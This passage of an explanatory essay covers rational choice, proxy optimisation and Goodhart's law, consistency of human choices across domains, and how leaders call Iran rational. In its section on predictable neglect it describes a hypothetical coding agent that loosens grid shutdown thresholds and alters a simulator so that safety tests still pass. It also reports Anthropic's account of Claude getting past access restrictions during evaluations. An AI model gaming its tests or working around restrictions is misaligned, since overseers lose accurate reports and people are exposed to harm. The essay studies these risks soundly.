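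Negative Dominance rules this out. Under this principle, if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer at least one of its possible outcomes to at least one of the other's. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that an agent with gaps across a rich enough range of outcomes can't satisfy both this principle and independence. The paper resolves the conflict by keeping the gaps and giving up independence. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses Negative Dominance and another principle mainly to argue against gaps in value, but also explains why someone might resist the argument. It would be odd if rules about gambles determined how their outcomes compare, since the outcomes seem more basic. And in some problems about infinite values, relatively weak assumptions imply that a complete ranking can't have a finite description.

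Thornley's main point still stands, since none of these responses provides the missing theorem. If gaps are permissible, a rational agent need not have a single utility function. A rational choice is still one that no available option beats, but often more than one choice will qualify. The owner of the album may keep it or take the egg, as long as they haven't already given up something better than the egg.

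### Coherence within one decision and across all of them

A person's preferences about holidays could be coherent, and so could their preferences about lunch, without the two sets being coherent together. In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim argues that this need not be a failure. He distinguishes local coherence, among the preferences a person uses in one decision, from global coherence, across every decision they could face.

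Kim begins with evidence that people don't have a fixed set of preferences. In a 1999 experiment, college students compared two job offers that differed only in pay and holiday. Job A paid $31,500 with 15 days off, and Job B paid $36,500 with 5 days off. Most chose Job B. After some distractions, the students saw Job A again beside a job with 5 days off and no stated salary, and had to name the salary that would make the two equally attractive. Most named a figure above $36,500. A student who said $40,000, for example, judged Job A to be as good as 5 days off with $40,000, which is better than Job B's 5 days off with $36,500. That answer implies that Job A is better than Job B.

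Psychologists call this a preference reversal and have found it many times since the late 1960s, including with real bets. Kim agrees with those who conclude that people construct many of their preferences when asked for them, and that the way the question is asked affects the result.

Kim then argues that global coherence can't be a requirement of rationality. A decision can be about anything, even a lottery whose prize is a donkey in a blue hat, so a globally coherent person would need to rank every possible outcome in every possible state of the world, described down to the last particle. Nobody can hold such a description in mind. People also can't build the ranking one detail at a time, because the value of one detail may depend on others, as the appeal of a salary may depend on where the job is. He compares the demand to asking people to rank dog whistles by how startling they sound,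 and insisting that the ranking be transitive. If people can't do the task, it makes no sense to demand that they do it coherently.

Limiting the demand to relevant possibilities doesn't help much. A chess player would still have to consider a vast number of ways the game could go, and someone planning a weekend would have to trace its effects on everyone they might meet.

Kim solves this by letting the person's goal for a decision determine what is relevant. A runner who hasn't trained properly might resolve to finish a marathon as long as it does no lasting damage. This goal makes two things matter, finishing and health, and settles how to trade them off. Finishing in temporary pain is better than stopping in good health, which is better than finishing with a permanent injury. The runner is rational in the minimal sense if their preferences for this decision are coherent and fit the goal.

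That standard is very lenient. Kim imagines a man, Steve, who must choose between two bets with the same expected winnings, one of which comes with a guaranteed flogging. If Steve's only goal is money, he can be indifferent between the bets and still meet the standard. Kim responds by assessing people at several levels, because they can also make better or worse decisions about which goals to use.

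| Level | What the person decides | Kim's name for someone who fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Which option to take, given a goal | Unintelligible | Prefers London to Dubai, Dubai to Singapore and Singapore to London |
| Second | Which goal to use for this decision | Myopic | Steve, who ignores the flogging |
| Third | How to choose goals across several decisions | Flip-flopper | The students who reversed their preferences between jobs |

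A person can therefore be rational at one level and not at another. Kim thinks we should ask how rational someone is and for what purpose, as we do with competence.

The obvious objection is that his argument from human limits proves less than it might seem to. Nobody can make every possible decision cohere, but anyone can check whether two answers about the same two jobs are consistent. In experiments from 1990 that Kim cites, researchers exploited people's reversals by trading with them, as Herb's trader does, and the reversals disappeared. The subjects could evidently be coherent across those bets once incoherence cost them money.

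Kim suggests that the students may have had different goals in the two tasks, such as saving money in the first and travelling in the second. This is possible, but an observer who can assign a new goal to each answer can explain any pair of answers, as we saw with the donor's two rationales. Kim admits it may be hard to say what the goals were.

He accepts that flip-floppers are irrational in some sense, but leaves open whether we can reasonably demand coherence across decisions. He suspects that it depends on how the decisions are related. One plausible test is whether the same objective applies to both decisions. Someone who likes seafood on holiday and steak at lunch has no single objective that both choices must serve. But a student who wants the better of two jobs has the same objective each time, so at least one of the student's two answers must be wrong by that standard.

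## What happens to everything else when one variable is optimised?

An agent can have a coherent objective, pursue it well, and still do serious damage to whatever the objective leaves out. The fund manager's objective gives the garden no weight, so if the manager could sell the garden and invest the money, that would serve the objective better than leaving the garden alone. Omitted variables often end up at an extreme because they compete for resources with the variables the objective includes.

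### Twelve units and three goods

Suppose we split 12 units of a resource, such as hours or pounds, among three goods. The true value of a split (a, b, c) is √a + √b + √c. Each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before, so the best split is 4 units each. An optimiser controls the split, but its objective is √a + √b, which omits the third good. This is a proxy objective, which stands in for the true objective but omits or distorts part of it. The optimiser starts at (1, 1, 10) and moves units from the third good to the first two, keeping those two equal.

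| Split | Proxy objective | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 10) | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| (2.5, 2.5, 7) | 3.16 | 5.81 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| (5.5, 5.5, 1) | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| (6, 6, 0) | 4.90 | 4.90 |

True value rises along with the proxy at first because the first two goods are so scarce. After (4, 4, 4) it falls, and it ends lower than it began. Most of the fall comes at the end, when taking the last unit from the third good adds 0.21 to the proxy but lowers true value by 0.79. Just before that, at (5.5, 5.5, 1), true value is still higher than at the start.

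This pattern is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives the example of a university department that tries to maximise its number of publications. At first this improves its research. Later the staff publish many variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

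### Why the omitted good runs out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that what happened to the third good is typical. Its model describes the world by L attributes, all of which matter to a human. A robot changes the world to raise a proxy that depends on only J of them, with J < L. Each attribute has a lower bound, and a state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C represents limited resources. In the example, L = 3, J = 2, C = a + b + c − 12, and the lower bounds are 0.

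They prove in Theorem 1 that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. They first assume the opposite, that the robot settles while an omitted attribute is still above its lower bound, as at (5.5, 5.5, 1).

1. The robot can lower that attribute slightly. This doesn't affect the proxy, which does not depend on the attribute.
2. Doing so frees some resources, because C is strictly increasing, meaning that more of any attribute always uses up more of what is available.
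3. The robot can spend these resources on a counted attribute. Because C is continuous, there is always some increase small enough to afford.
4. The proxy is now higher, because it is strictly increasing in every attribute it counts.

So the robot had not yet reached the highest possible proxy score, which contradicts the assumption that it optimises completely. The theorem also assumes that the optimisation converges, since otherwise there is no final state to describe, and that the proxy is continuous, so that its value in the final state is the one the robot was approaching.

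If the third good had its own budget, the second step would fail, because cutting that good would free nothing for the other two. The optimiser would then have no reason to change it.

The proof doesn't use the human's utility function, so it shows where the omitted attributes end up but not whether this is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state is not necessarily suboptimal.

### When is the end worse than the beginning?

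Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for every incomplete proxy to eventually take true utility below any level we name, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that if we push far enough in any direction, we reach a state that is either impossible or worth less than u.

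"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates the problem with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The system gets a score for each, and its true value is the sum of the four scores. No score can be negative, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. If the designers reward only the sum of revenue and engagement, those two scores each rise to about 7.07 and the other two fall to 0. The total falls to about 14.1, although scores of 5 each would have given 20.

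Neth argues that the compactness condition is too weak because an omitted attribute may reach its lower bound before much harm is done. If our optimiser starts at (0.5, 0.5, 11), which is worth 4.73, it still ends at (6, 6, 0), but that is now better than where it started. Neth also argues that the condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. We could squeeze all the true values onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing their order. The optimiser would make the same moves and people would regret them just as much, but the condition would fail.

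Neth proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute start above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum be worse than the starting state. With none of the third good, no split is worth more than 4.90. The condition therefore holds for a start at (1, 1, 10), which is worth more than that, but not for one at (0.5, 0.5, 11). Together, Actual Balance and Theorem 1 imply that complete optimisation leaves things worse than doing nothing.

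The condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but people can still use it to check a proxy before handing it over, by asking whether the proxy omits anything whose complete loss would outweigh every possible gain. Neither condition shows how soon the harm would arrive, because the theorems concern only the long-run result of optimisation.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

Neth also points out that the model covers only proxies that omit something. A real proxy may include everything that matters but weight it wrongly, as when someone who doesn't know how important two attributes are just adds them up. We might hope such a proxy is safer, because giving up any attribute now lowers the optimiser's score.

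*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a discouraging answer for proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but may trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Cross and colleagues assume that the set of feasible states is bounded. The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible states where nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. They prove that optimising some proxy of this kind will drive true value down to a level η or below if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less.

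In the three-goods example, every split that uses all 12 units is on the frontier. The worst of these splits put everything into one good and are worth √12, or 3.46. Optimising the proxy 1.01a + b + c leads to one of them, (12, 0, 0). The proxy counts all three goods and favours the first by only 1%, but a unit of the first good always scores more than a unit of any other, so the optimiser puts all 12 units into it. The result is worth much less than the 4.90 that resulted from ignoring the third good.

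But a larger error in the weights can do far less harm. The proxy 1.1√a + √b + √c favours the first good by 10%, but leads to about (4.52, 3.74, 3.74), which is worth 5.99. Under this proxy, unlike the other, a good becomes more valuable as it becomes scarce. In this example, capturing this effect of scarcity matters more than getting the weights exactly right.

Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that have been tested for how often they disagree with human values. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. If both trains turn, they crash.

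| What the trains do | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's values are correct for three of the four states, but a strong optimiser will choose the fourth. More generally, suppose there are N states, which people value on a scale from 0 to 1, and that they don't value them all equally or consider any of them perfect. A proxy that leads to the worst state can then pass the test if and only if the test allows a disagreement rate of at least 1/N, which amounts to being wrong about one state. With 20 switches there are over a million states, and a proxy that is wrong about only one of them can still lead to the worst state.

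The test can be a little looser if people consider some states perfect. If there are m perfect states and people assign at least three different values overall, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about at least m + 1 states, because it must undervalue every perfect state and overvalue the worst one.

As Cross and colleagues acknowledge, these theorems show that disastrous proxies exist, but not that they are likely. For example, nobody would expect training to produce a proxy that is right about every railway state except the crash. To estimate how likely disastrous proxies are, we would need to know which proxies training tends to produce. If we assume that it favours simple ones, the estimate depends on the programming language we use to measure simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about inferring preferences had the same gap.

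*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that bad outcomes are the normal result when a sufficiently capable agent maximises a fixed objective about outcomes. To prevent this, a designer would have to describe a safe outcome and a long list of alternatives, because any particular outcome may turn out to be unattainable. The paper suggests that for an agent managing a company's software, the description might take millions or billions of terabytes. But the proof assumes that learning how good one outcome is doesn't help the agent judge others, except perhaps very similar ones. Human values have more structure than that, since someone who knows how much people value clean water can make a good guess about how much they value clean air.

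One error that seems likely in practice is mistaking a means for an end. Alice may choose vegetables over ice cream for her health, although she dislikes the taste, and an assistant that learns from her choices could conclude that she enjoys vegetables for their own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how harmful such a mistake can be. In its example, an agent must pass through an unpleasant state, worth −1, to reach a large reward M, and then has a long wait before it can try again. The proxy is correct except that it values the unpleasant state at M/20. If M is large and the wait is long enough, the agent maximises the proxy by staying in the unpleasant state forever, which is the worst possible result by the true standard.

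### When the rest comes to no harm

An omitted variable is safe if the agent needs it, as the racing driver needs the tyres. An omitted variable can also fall to its minimum without any loss of true value. Suppose there are 5 units to divide between x and y, the true value is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only y. The optimiser puts all 5 units into y, which is also the best split by the true standard.

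Satiation can also help. If the optimiser in the main example gains nothing from having more than 5 units of either of the first two goods, it needs to take only 8 units from the third and can stop at (5, 5, 2), which is worth 5.89. This breaks the assumption that more of a counted attribute is always better. But the optimiser still gives the third good no weight, so throwing away the last 2 units would make no difference to its objective.

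People can also limit how far the optimisation goes. Neth suggests stopping as soon as true value begins to fall, then looking for a better proxy. People would have to notice the fall, which is difficult if the effects are delayed or may have another cause. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law for an agent that stays close to a baseline, the best it could do knowing nothing about its environment or what people want. Even if the designer can convey very little about what people want, some proxy and some degree of optimisation will beat the baseline on average. The law doesn't provide a way to find that degree. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best tenth of its possible actions instead of always taking the best one.

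Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider forbidding the robot to change the omitted attributes. With a suitable proxy, every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, so the rule prevents harm. But an optimiser that starts at (1, 1, 10) and can't touch the third good has only 2 units to allocate. These are already allocated in the best way, so the rule also prevents any improvement.

The result is better if the human changes the proxy at each step. The human lets the robot trade only between the attribute where an extra unit is worth most and the one where it is worth least, and holds everything else fixed. From (1, 1, 10), the robot might first even out the first and third attributes to reach (5.5, 1, 5.5), worth 5.69, and then the first and second to reach (3.25, 3.25, 5.5), worth 5.95. Further trades of this kind bring it closer to (4, 4, 4). Neth objects that the human must be able to measure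 every attribute to do this, but people usually use a proxy because they can't.

### Paying for one of two tasks

Employers face a similar problem with workers. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers an explanation for why firms often pay fixed wages, even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. In the paper's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others.

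Imagine a machinist who spends eight hours a day making parts and maintaining the machine, and finds the two equally tiring. The employer can count the parts but can't judge the maintenance. On a fixed wage, the machinist earns the same either way and may as well divide the day as the employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus of even a penny a part, every hour of maintenance costs the machinist money. A machinist who cares only about pay and effort will stop maintaining the machine. If the machine soon breaks down without maintenance, the employer would do better to pay no bonus.

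By the same reasoning, we should expect a bonus to change behaviour most among workers on a flat wage. A machinist already paid by the part has a reason to skip maintenance even without a bonus.

### Neglect is predictable

Anyone who knows the optimiser's objective and resource limits can predict, without watching the optimiser act, that the third good will run out. But they can't predict from Theorem 1 which route the optimiser will take or how long it will need.

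Now suppose an erratic agent splits the 12 units at random, with every split equally likely. It unpredictably leaves the third good with less than one unit about 16% of the time, but its splits are worth 5.54 on average, compared with 4.90 for the competent optimiser. Marklund and colleagues (2026) make the same point about catastrophes, arguing that the danger comes from extraordinary competence and that random behaviour is safe. They imagine a coding agent that manages the software for an electricity grid. An agent acting at random would probably never get a change accepted, but a highly capable one with the objective of minimising outages and passing simulated safety tests might loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

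Real systems provide milder examples. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's AI model, Claude, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). When Anthropic assessed some earlier and more serious cybersecurity incidents, it found that the models never deviated from attempting the exercises they had been given.

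If a system puts its task above a restriction, developers can expect trouble wherever the restriction hinders the task and the system can get round it, and they can protect those places in advance. But they can't tell from a few workarounds how much weight the system gives to restrictions. It may give them none, or too little, or it may not have recognised that a restriction applied. Developers could test this by making the restriction explicit and varying how much of the task the system must give up to obey it. Even when obeying would mean giving up very little of the task, a system that gives restrictions no weight will break them, but one that gives them some weight will obey.

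## Are people who choose consistently in one part of life consistent in others?

Success at one objective is evidence of success at another only if something links the two. In people, the link could be a general ability to choose well. Someone with this ability would be as careful with savings as with groceries or gifts. Economists can look for it by measuring how consistently people choose in several areas, using a score such as the CCEI, and checking whether the same people score highest in each.

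### Investments and groceries

Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using the Chinese supermarket records and the token experiment described earlier. They selected 6,144 customers who had bought meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months, and 1,055 of them made the experiment's 22 investment choices at a nearby store. Everyone faced the same exchange rates, so the test was equally hard for all of them.

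The average consistency score was 0.941 for investments and 0.946 for groceries. Simulated people who chose at random averaged 0.635 and 0.847, so most customers did much better than chance in both settings. But customers' scores in one setting were almost unrelated to their scores in the other. The rank correlation was −0.01, where 1 would mean that both scores put everyone in the same order and 0 would mean that one order didn't help predict the other. Three other measures of inconsistency gave correlations between −0.01 and 0.05.

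The typical customer was fairly consistent at both investing and shopping, but someone's rank for consistency among the investors doesn't help us predict their rank among the shoppers.

The mismatch could be due to the kind of choice or to the setting. To find out, Chen and colleagues gave 302 other customers three tasks on similar screens: the investment task, sharing money with a stranger, and spending 50 yuan on ham and tomatoes. They also compared different kinds of food and different years within the supermarket records.

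| Consistency scores compared | People | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Investing (experiment) and buying meat and vegetables (supermarket) | 1,055 | −0.01 |
| Investing and sharing (experiment) | 302 | 0.41 |
| Investing and buying food (experiment) | 302 | 0.31 |
| Sharing and buying food (experiment) | 302 | 0.25 |
| Different pairs of food categories (supermarket) | 822 | −0.05 to 0.17 |
| Different pairs of years (supermarket) | 938 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

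The ham-and-tomato task resembles grocery shopping in everything but the setting, yet its scores correlated moderately with investment scores. This suggests that the setting matters more than the goods. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers could have compared scores on the task with the same people's real shopping, but most of the 302 participants didn't shop at the chain often enough.

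### What could hide a link?

Supermarket choices look much noisier than experimental ones. Chen and colleagues took the share of the budget that each person spent on each good in each round, shuffled these shares among the rounds up to 10,000 times, and recalculated the score each time. They classed a person as an approximate utility maximiser if fewer than 5% of the shuffled records scored higher than the real one. In the investment task 77% of people qualified, compared with 23% in the supermarket. People who qualified in the investment task were no more likely than the rest to qualify in the supermarket.

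A household can fail this test without shopping at random. If it spends about two-thirds of its food money on meat every month, it may be following a steady plan or habit. But because the monthly shares are nearly equal, shuffling them barely changes the score, so the test can't distinguish the plan or habit from chance.

Some of the noise comes from circumstances that have nothing to do with ability. People's tastes seemed to differ between mealtimes and other hours, and between discounted and full-price purchases, but these effects were small. Pooling a customer's mealtime purchases with the rest lowered the CCEI by 0.035, compared with 0.030 for pooling two random halves of the same size. For discounts, the figures were 0.033 and 0.030. The test's assumptions, such as that nothing outside the meat and vegetable aisles affects what a household wants from them, may be a larger source of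 error.

The two settings also seem to require different skills. Customers who shopped on ten more days a month had supermarket scores about 0.024 higher, but their investment scores were not measurably better. Participants who solved more puzzles in a short intelligence test were better at avoiding plainly inferior investments, but no more consistent as shoppers. Chen and colleagues suggest that shopping is a routine task, while the experiment is an unfamiliar problem that people have to work out.

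The correlations between the experimental tasks may make consistency seem more general than it is, because people can use the same shortcut on similar screens. When the two exchange rates were nearly equal, about a quarter of participants kept choosing options near the middle. Among those who did this when investing, 45% also did it when sharing, compared with 20% of the others. Someone who habitually picks the middle could look consistent in both tasks, but this would be weak evidence of how they pursue either objective.

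The correlations within the supermarket data rise when researchers assume more about people's preferences. GARP requires only that some increasing utility function fit the purchases. Chen and colleagues also tried a stricter test, under which a household with more to spend at the same prices must want more of both goods. Scores on this test correlated at 0.45 to 0.50 between periods. Scores for how well a standard utility formula fitted the purchases correlated at 0.42 to 0.53. The correlation between the supermarket and the experiment stayed close to zero on both measures.

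The extra structure may remove noise and reveal a stable skill, but the higher correlations in the supermarket may also partly reflect households that keep departing from the same formula. A household that always replaces vegetables with meat when it has more to spend would fail the stricter test every year without making any mistake. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi (2026), in *What Does Structural Noise Measure?*, found a similar problem in four investment studies. The "noise" in their fitted model was higher both for people who chose inconsistently and for people who chose consistently in a way the model couldn't represent. When they predicted the noise in a new sample, inconsistency alone accounted for 33% of the variation between people, while inconsistency and poor fit together accounted for 82%.

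### How repeatable is a consistency score?

If people's scores change when they repeat the same task, we shouldn't expect them to match across different tasks. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, measured the reliability of scores in eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than measurement error. For the CCEI, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.63, which is poor to moderate by the usual standards. In one group it was 0.51 after five months, about the same as within a single session, so the real differences between people seem to last.

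The figures seem to be low mainly because people's scores are so similar. Most are close to 1, so a few small slips decide who ranks above whom. The average score for everyone predicted a person's second score about twice as accurately as that person's own first score did. Nitsch and colleagues also let participants revise some of their choices, in case careless mistakes were lowering the figures, but this improved neither consistency nor reliability.

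A weakness of the CCEI is that it depends only on a person's worst violation. In *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, scores from two rounds of testing correlated at −0.03 on the CCEI, but at 0.30 and 0.35 on two indices less sensitive to a single bad choice.

Nitsch and colleagues had people share money with their best friend using a diagram, a slider or a list of options. The objective was the same each time, but reliability between versions was only 0.07 to 0.41. Changing the screen design seems to alter the ranking of participants about as much as changing the objective did in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

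Unreliable scores weaken any correlation between them, so we need to ask whether this alone could explain the result for investors and shoppers. If both scores measured one ability and differed only through error, we would expect

correlation = √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second).

A reliability of 0.5 is a generous estimate for investments, and the correlations between different pairs of years suggest about 0.15 for groceries. A single shared ability should then produce a correlation of about √(0.5 × 0.15) ≈ 0.27. With 1,055 people, the margin of error is only about ±0.06, so the observed −0.01 is clearly too low. Unreliability could explain it only if the stable part of a grocery score reflected something other than an ability, such as how often a household has guests. Within the experiment, correcting for unreliability strengthens the case for a shared ability.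 If each task has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation of 0.41 between investing and sharing implies an underlying correlation of about 0.8.

### The case for a general ability

The best-known evidence for a general ability comes from *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), which gave members of a representative Dutch panel 25 investment choices and scored their consistency. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. A 2011 version of the paper reports that this comparison controls for current income, education and family structure, and that adding past income, risk tolerance and personality changed the result little. Choi and colleagues conclude that the experiment measures an ability that applies across domains. Silverman (2015), one of the team, called wealth a relatively "strong test" because, for a given income,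 it reflects countless decisions about risk, delay and other people.

The association is impressive for such an unreliable score, but wealth doesn't measure consistency. Someone who would rather travel while young than be rich at sixty may choose with perfect consistency and end up with little money. The experiment and the wealth measure are also both about money, so people who pursue it consistently in the experiment may well accumulate more of it in life and still be erratic about food or friends. The Dutch and Chinese results are therefore compatible. In a September 2025 revision, Chen and colleagues add that consistency in the experiment and consistency in the supermarket predict different things about consumer behaviour.

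Other evidence comes from more similar tasks. The economist Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and three co-authors tested an education programme in 2018 and recorded choices about risk and delay. Chen and colleagues calculated from their data a correlation of 0.51 between consistency in the two kinds of choice, which is about as high as the reliability of such scores allows.

In *Rationality and Cooperation*, Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026) scored participants on the consistency of 25 investment choices and divided them into four groups by score. Members of each group then played one another in a very different kind of decision, a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the two players earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. The most consistent group cooperated more and earned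 more, mainly because its members made fewer mistakes in carrying out their chosen strategies. More intelligent players also did better, but mainly because they responded better to what others did.

Careful execution seems to be a skill that people take from one task to another, at least within a single session in which both tasks pay money. Part of the benefit, though, came from careful players being grouped with other careful players.

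A good score may also reflect something other than ability. Suppose one account pays 0.8 yuan a token and the other 0.2, and each has a 50% chance of paying out. Putting all 100 tokens in the second account gives a 50% chance of 20 yuan, while putting them in the first gives the same chance of 80 yuan. Someone who always puts everything in the second account, whatever the rates, still gets a perfect CCEI of 1, because a utility function that depends only on that account's payout fits every choice. To catch such cases, Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues used a stricter index that also penalises plainly inferior choices.

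Caliari (2026), in *On the relation between rationality and consistency*, argues that extra requirements like this one may produce the correlations between consistency and ability. In an experiment that isolated consistency, less sophisticated people often looked consistent because they followed simple rules, while more sophisticated people sometimes looked inconsistent because they randomised on purpose. If that is common, a high consistency score is an unreliable sign of skill even within one task.

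### Knowing what you want

People can also be more consistent in some areas because they know their own preferences better there. *The development of consistent decision-making across economic domains* (Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which children aged 5 to 11 chose between pairs of toys, pairs of lotteries, and pairs of ways to share things with someone else. With toys, children became more consistent as they learned what they liked most and least. With sharing, they gradually learned what they liked most, and with lotteries, what they liked least.

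A child who knows only which lottery is worst will always avoid it, but may contradict herself about the others. She can therefore be consistent about toys and inconsistent about lotteries, even if she is just as careful about the lotteries. General skills such as logical reasoning and control of attention could not fully account for the pattern. Frequent shoppers were also more consistent in the supermarket, perhaps because they had more practice there at finding out what they wanted.

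People can have different attitudes in different parts of life without being inconsistent, although an observer can easily mistake the difference for inconsistency. Chen and colleagues cite a 2002 study by the psychologist Elke Weber and two co-authors, which found that people's willingness to take risks varied between financial, health, recreational, ethical and social decisions. A skydiver who keeps all her savings in the bank doesn't contradict herself, because she wants excitement from skydiving and security from her savings. She would look inconsistent only to someone who assumed that she should be equally cautious about both.

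Attitudes to risk carry over to some extent from one part of life to another. In *Beyond money*, Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues asked 304 adults how likely they were to take various risks in six areas, then had them make 120 choices between a sure payment and a gamble. A statistical model with a general attitude to risk underlying the six specific ones fitted the answers much better than a model without it, although the fit was still poor. The general attitude also predicted the gambling choices better than people's specific attitude to investing did. A financial adviser could therefore learn something from a client's answers about health and hobbies, but not enough to assume that the client treats every risk alike.

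### Do people take more care when mistakes cost more?

The economist Bryan Caplan attributes uneven rationality to incentives rather than ability. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), he argues that people get comfort or pride from some beliefs and keep them as long as the beliefs do them little harm. He calls this rational irrationality.

An importer might like to believe that foreign goods are ruining the country, and be willing to pay £5 a year to go on believing it. Acting on the belief at work would cost him thousands of pounds, so he buys wherever goods are cheapest. At an election he can vote for a tariff that would cost him £1,000. If his vote has one chance in ten million of deciding the result, the expected cost of voting for the tariff is a hundredth of a penny. He can reason carefully about suppliers and carelessly about trade policy, and still serve an objective that includes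 both money and the comfort of his belief.

Stephen Earle Bennett and Jeffrey Friedman objected in 2008 that Caplan describes voters as knowingly choosing their errors, when most have never learned much economics and can be wrong without any motive. Caplan's theory can survive this objection if people only need to sense when a mistake would harm them and start checking then, without already knowing the truth. But his theory still implies that people will correct themselves when their mistakes would harm them more, while Bennett and Friedman's explanation implies that they will stay wrong until they learn something new.

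Experiments support both explanations. In 2015, the political scientist John Bullock and colleagues found that paying people small amounts for correct answers, and for admitting they didn't know, sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. The bettors who stopped reversing their preferences once traders exploited them also fit Caplan's account. But in a study published in 2023, the economist Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for solving standard reasoning problems. The students took about 40% longer and did only slightly better, if at all, which suggests that extra effort doesn't always make up for lacking the right method.

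Incentives don't explain the supermarket results well either. The average participant spent 482 yuan a month on meat and vegetables, and a CCEI of 0.946 implies that about 5.4% of that, or 26 yuan, was wasted. The average payment in the experiment was 57 yuan, so a similar share would be about 3 yuan, and Chen and colleagues paid only one participant in ten. Mistakes therefore cost more in the supermarket, where choices looked more random. Participants in Nitsch and colleagues' first study were fairly consistent even though they were dividing imaginary money.

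These comparisons don't directly test Caplan's theory, because it is about beliefs that people enjoy holding, and few people have strong feelings about the price of cabbage. A consistency test also would not detect the importer's error. If he believes that tariffs make the country richer, and wants it to be richer, he can vote for them at every election without contradicting himself.

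## What does it tell us to call an adversary rational?

Governments have to judge a foreign leadership's rationality from a few decisions, often made in secret, because they cannot give it 25 investment choices and score the answers for consistency. Politicians then tend to sum up the judgement in one word. Elkus (2013), in *Do Some Men Want to Watch The World Burn?*, described this habit in the American debate about Iran. Hawks called the Iranian government irrational and concluded that it would destroy itself for its religious ideology, while doves pointed to its record of protecting its own survival and concluded that it would never risk destruction.

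Elkus thought neither forecast followed. In game theory, he wrote, a rational actor only needs preferences coherent enough for it to make choices. A government with apocalyptic aims could meet that standard, but its aims would still be a poor guide to its next move, because it would first have to turn them into a workable strategy. A government that badly wanted to survive could still end up at war because it had poor information or thought the alternative was worse.

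### The same word in 2026

The United States and Israel fought Iran in June 2025 and attacked it again in late February 2026. Shortly before the second attack, US secretary of state Marco Rubio said that Iran's clerics make geopolitical decisions "on the basis of pure theology" (Iran International, *'We are dealing with radical Shiite clerics' in Iran talks, Rubio says*, 2026). Days after it began, defence secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of "crazy regimes like Iran" (Iran International, *Iran 'hell-bent on prophetic Islamist delusions' cannot have nuclear weapons, Hegseth says*, 2026).

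Israel killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other senior figures. In April President Trump called their successors "much more reasonable than the lunatics", the news agency JNS reported. By October he had changed his mind. Alexei Petrov (2026) reported in the Russian outlet Vesti that Trump said to supporters in Tennessee that he regularly tells Iran's leaders they are crazy.

We learn little from any of these remarks about how Iran's leaders make decisions. An analysis from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, described the new leaders as more hardline than the men they replaced, based on their careers in the Revolutionary Guards. Trump praised them while he thought negotiations were going well, so he seems to have used "reasonable" to mean something like "willing to make a deal".

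Analysts use the word more carefully, but they don't agree on what it means either. In *Washington's Four Wrong Assumptions About the Iran War*, Moinian (2026) lists first the assumption that the regime is a rational actor weighing costs and benefits. She accepts that the regime has been cautious when its existence was at stake, but argues that its revolutionary identity makes ordinary compromise feel like apostasy. In decision theory this is not evidence of irrationality, because leaders can weigh apostasy like any other cost. A commentary in The Cipher Brief calls Iran's leaders rational "in their own way", which fits the theory better, but nobody can use that description to predict what they will do until someone explains what their way is.

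Neither camp's expectations were met. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) concluded in July that military pressure had not produced the collapse or capitulation that Washington expected. But Iran had signed a memorandum of understanding with the United States in June, which a government indifferent to costs would hardly have done.

### Choosing a war that is probably lost

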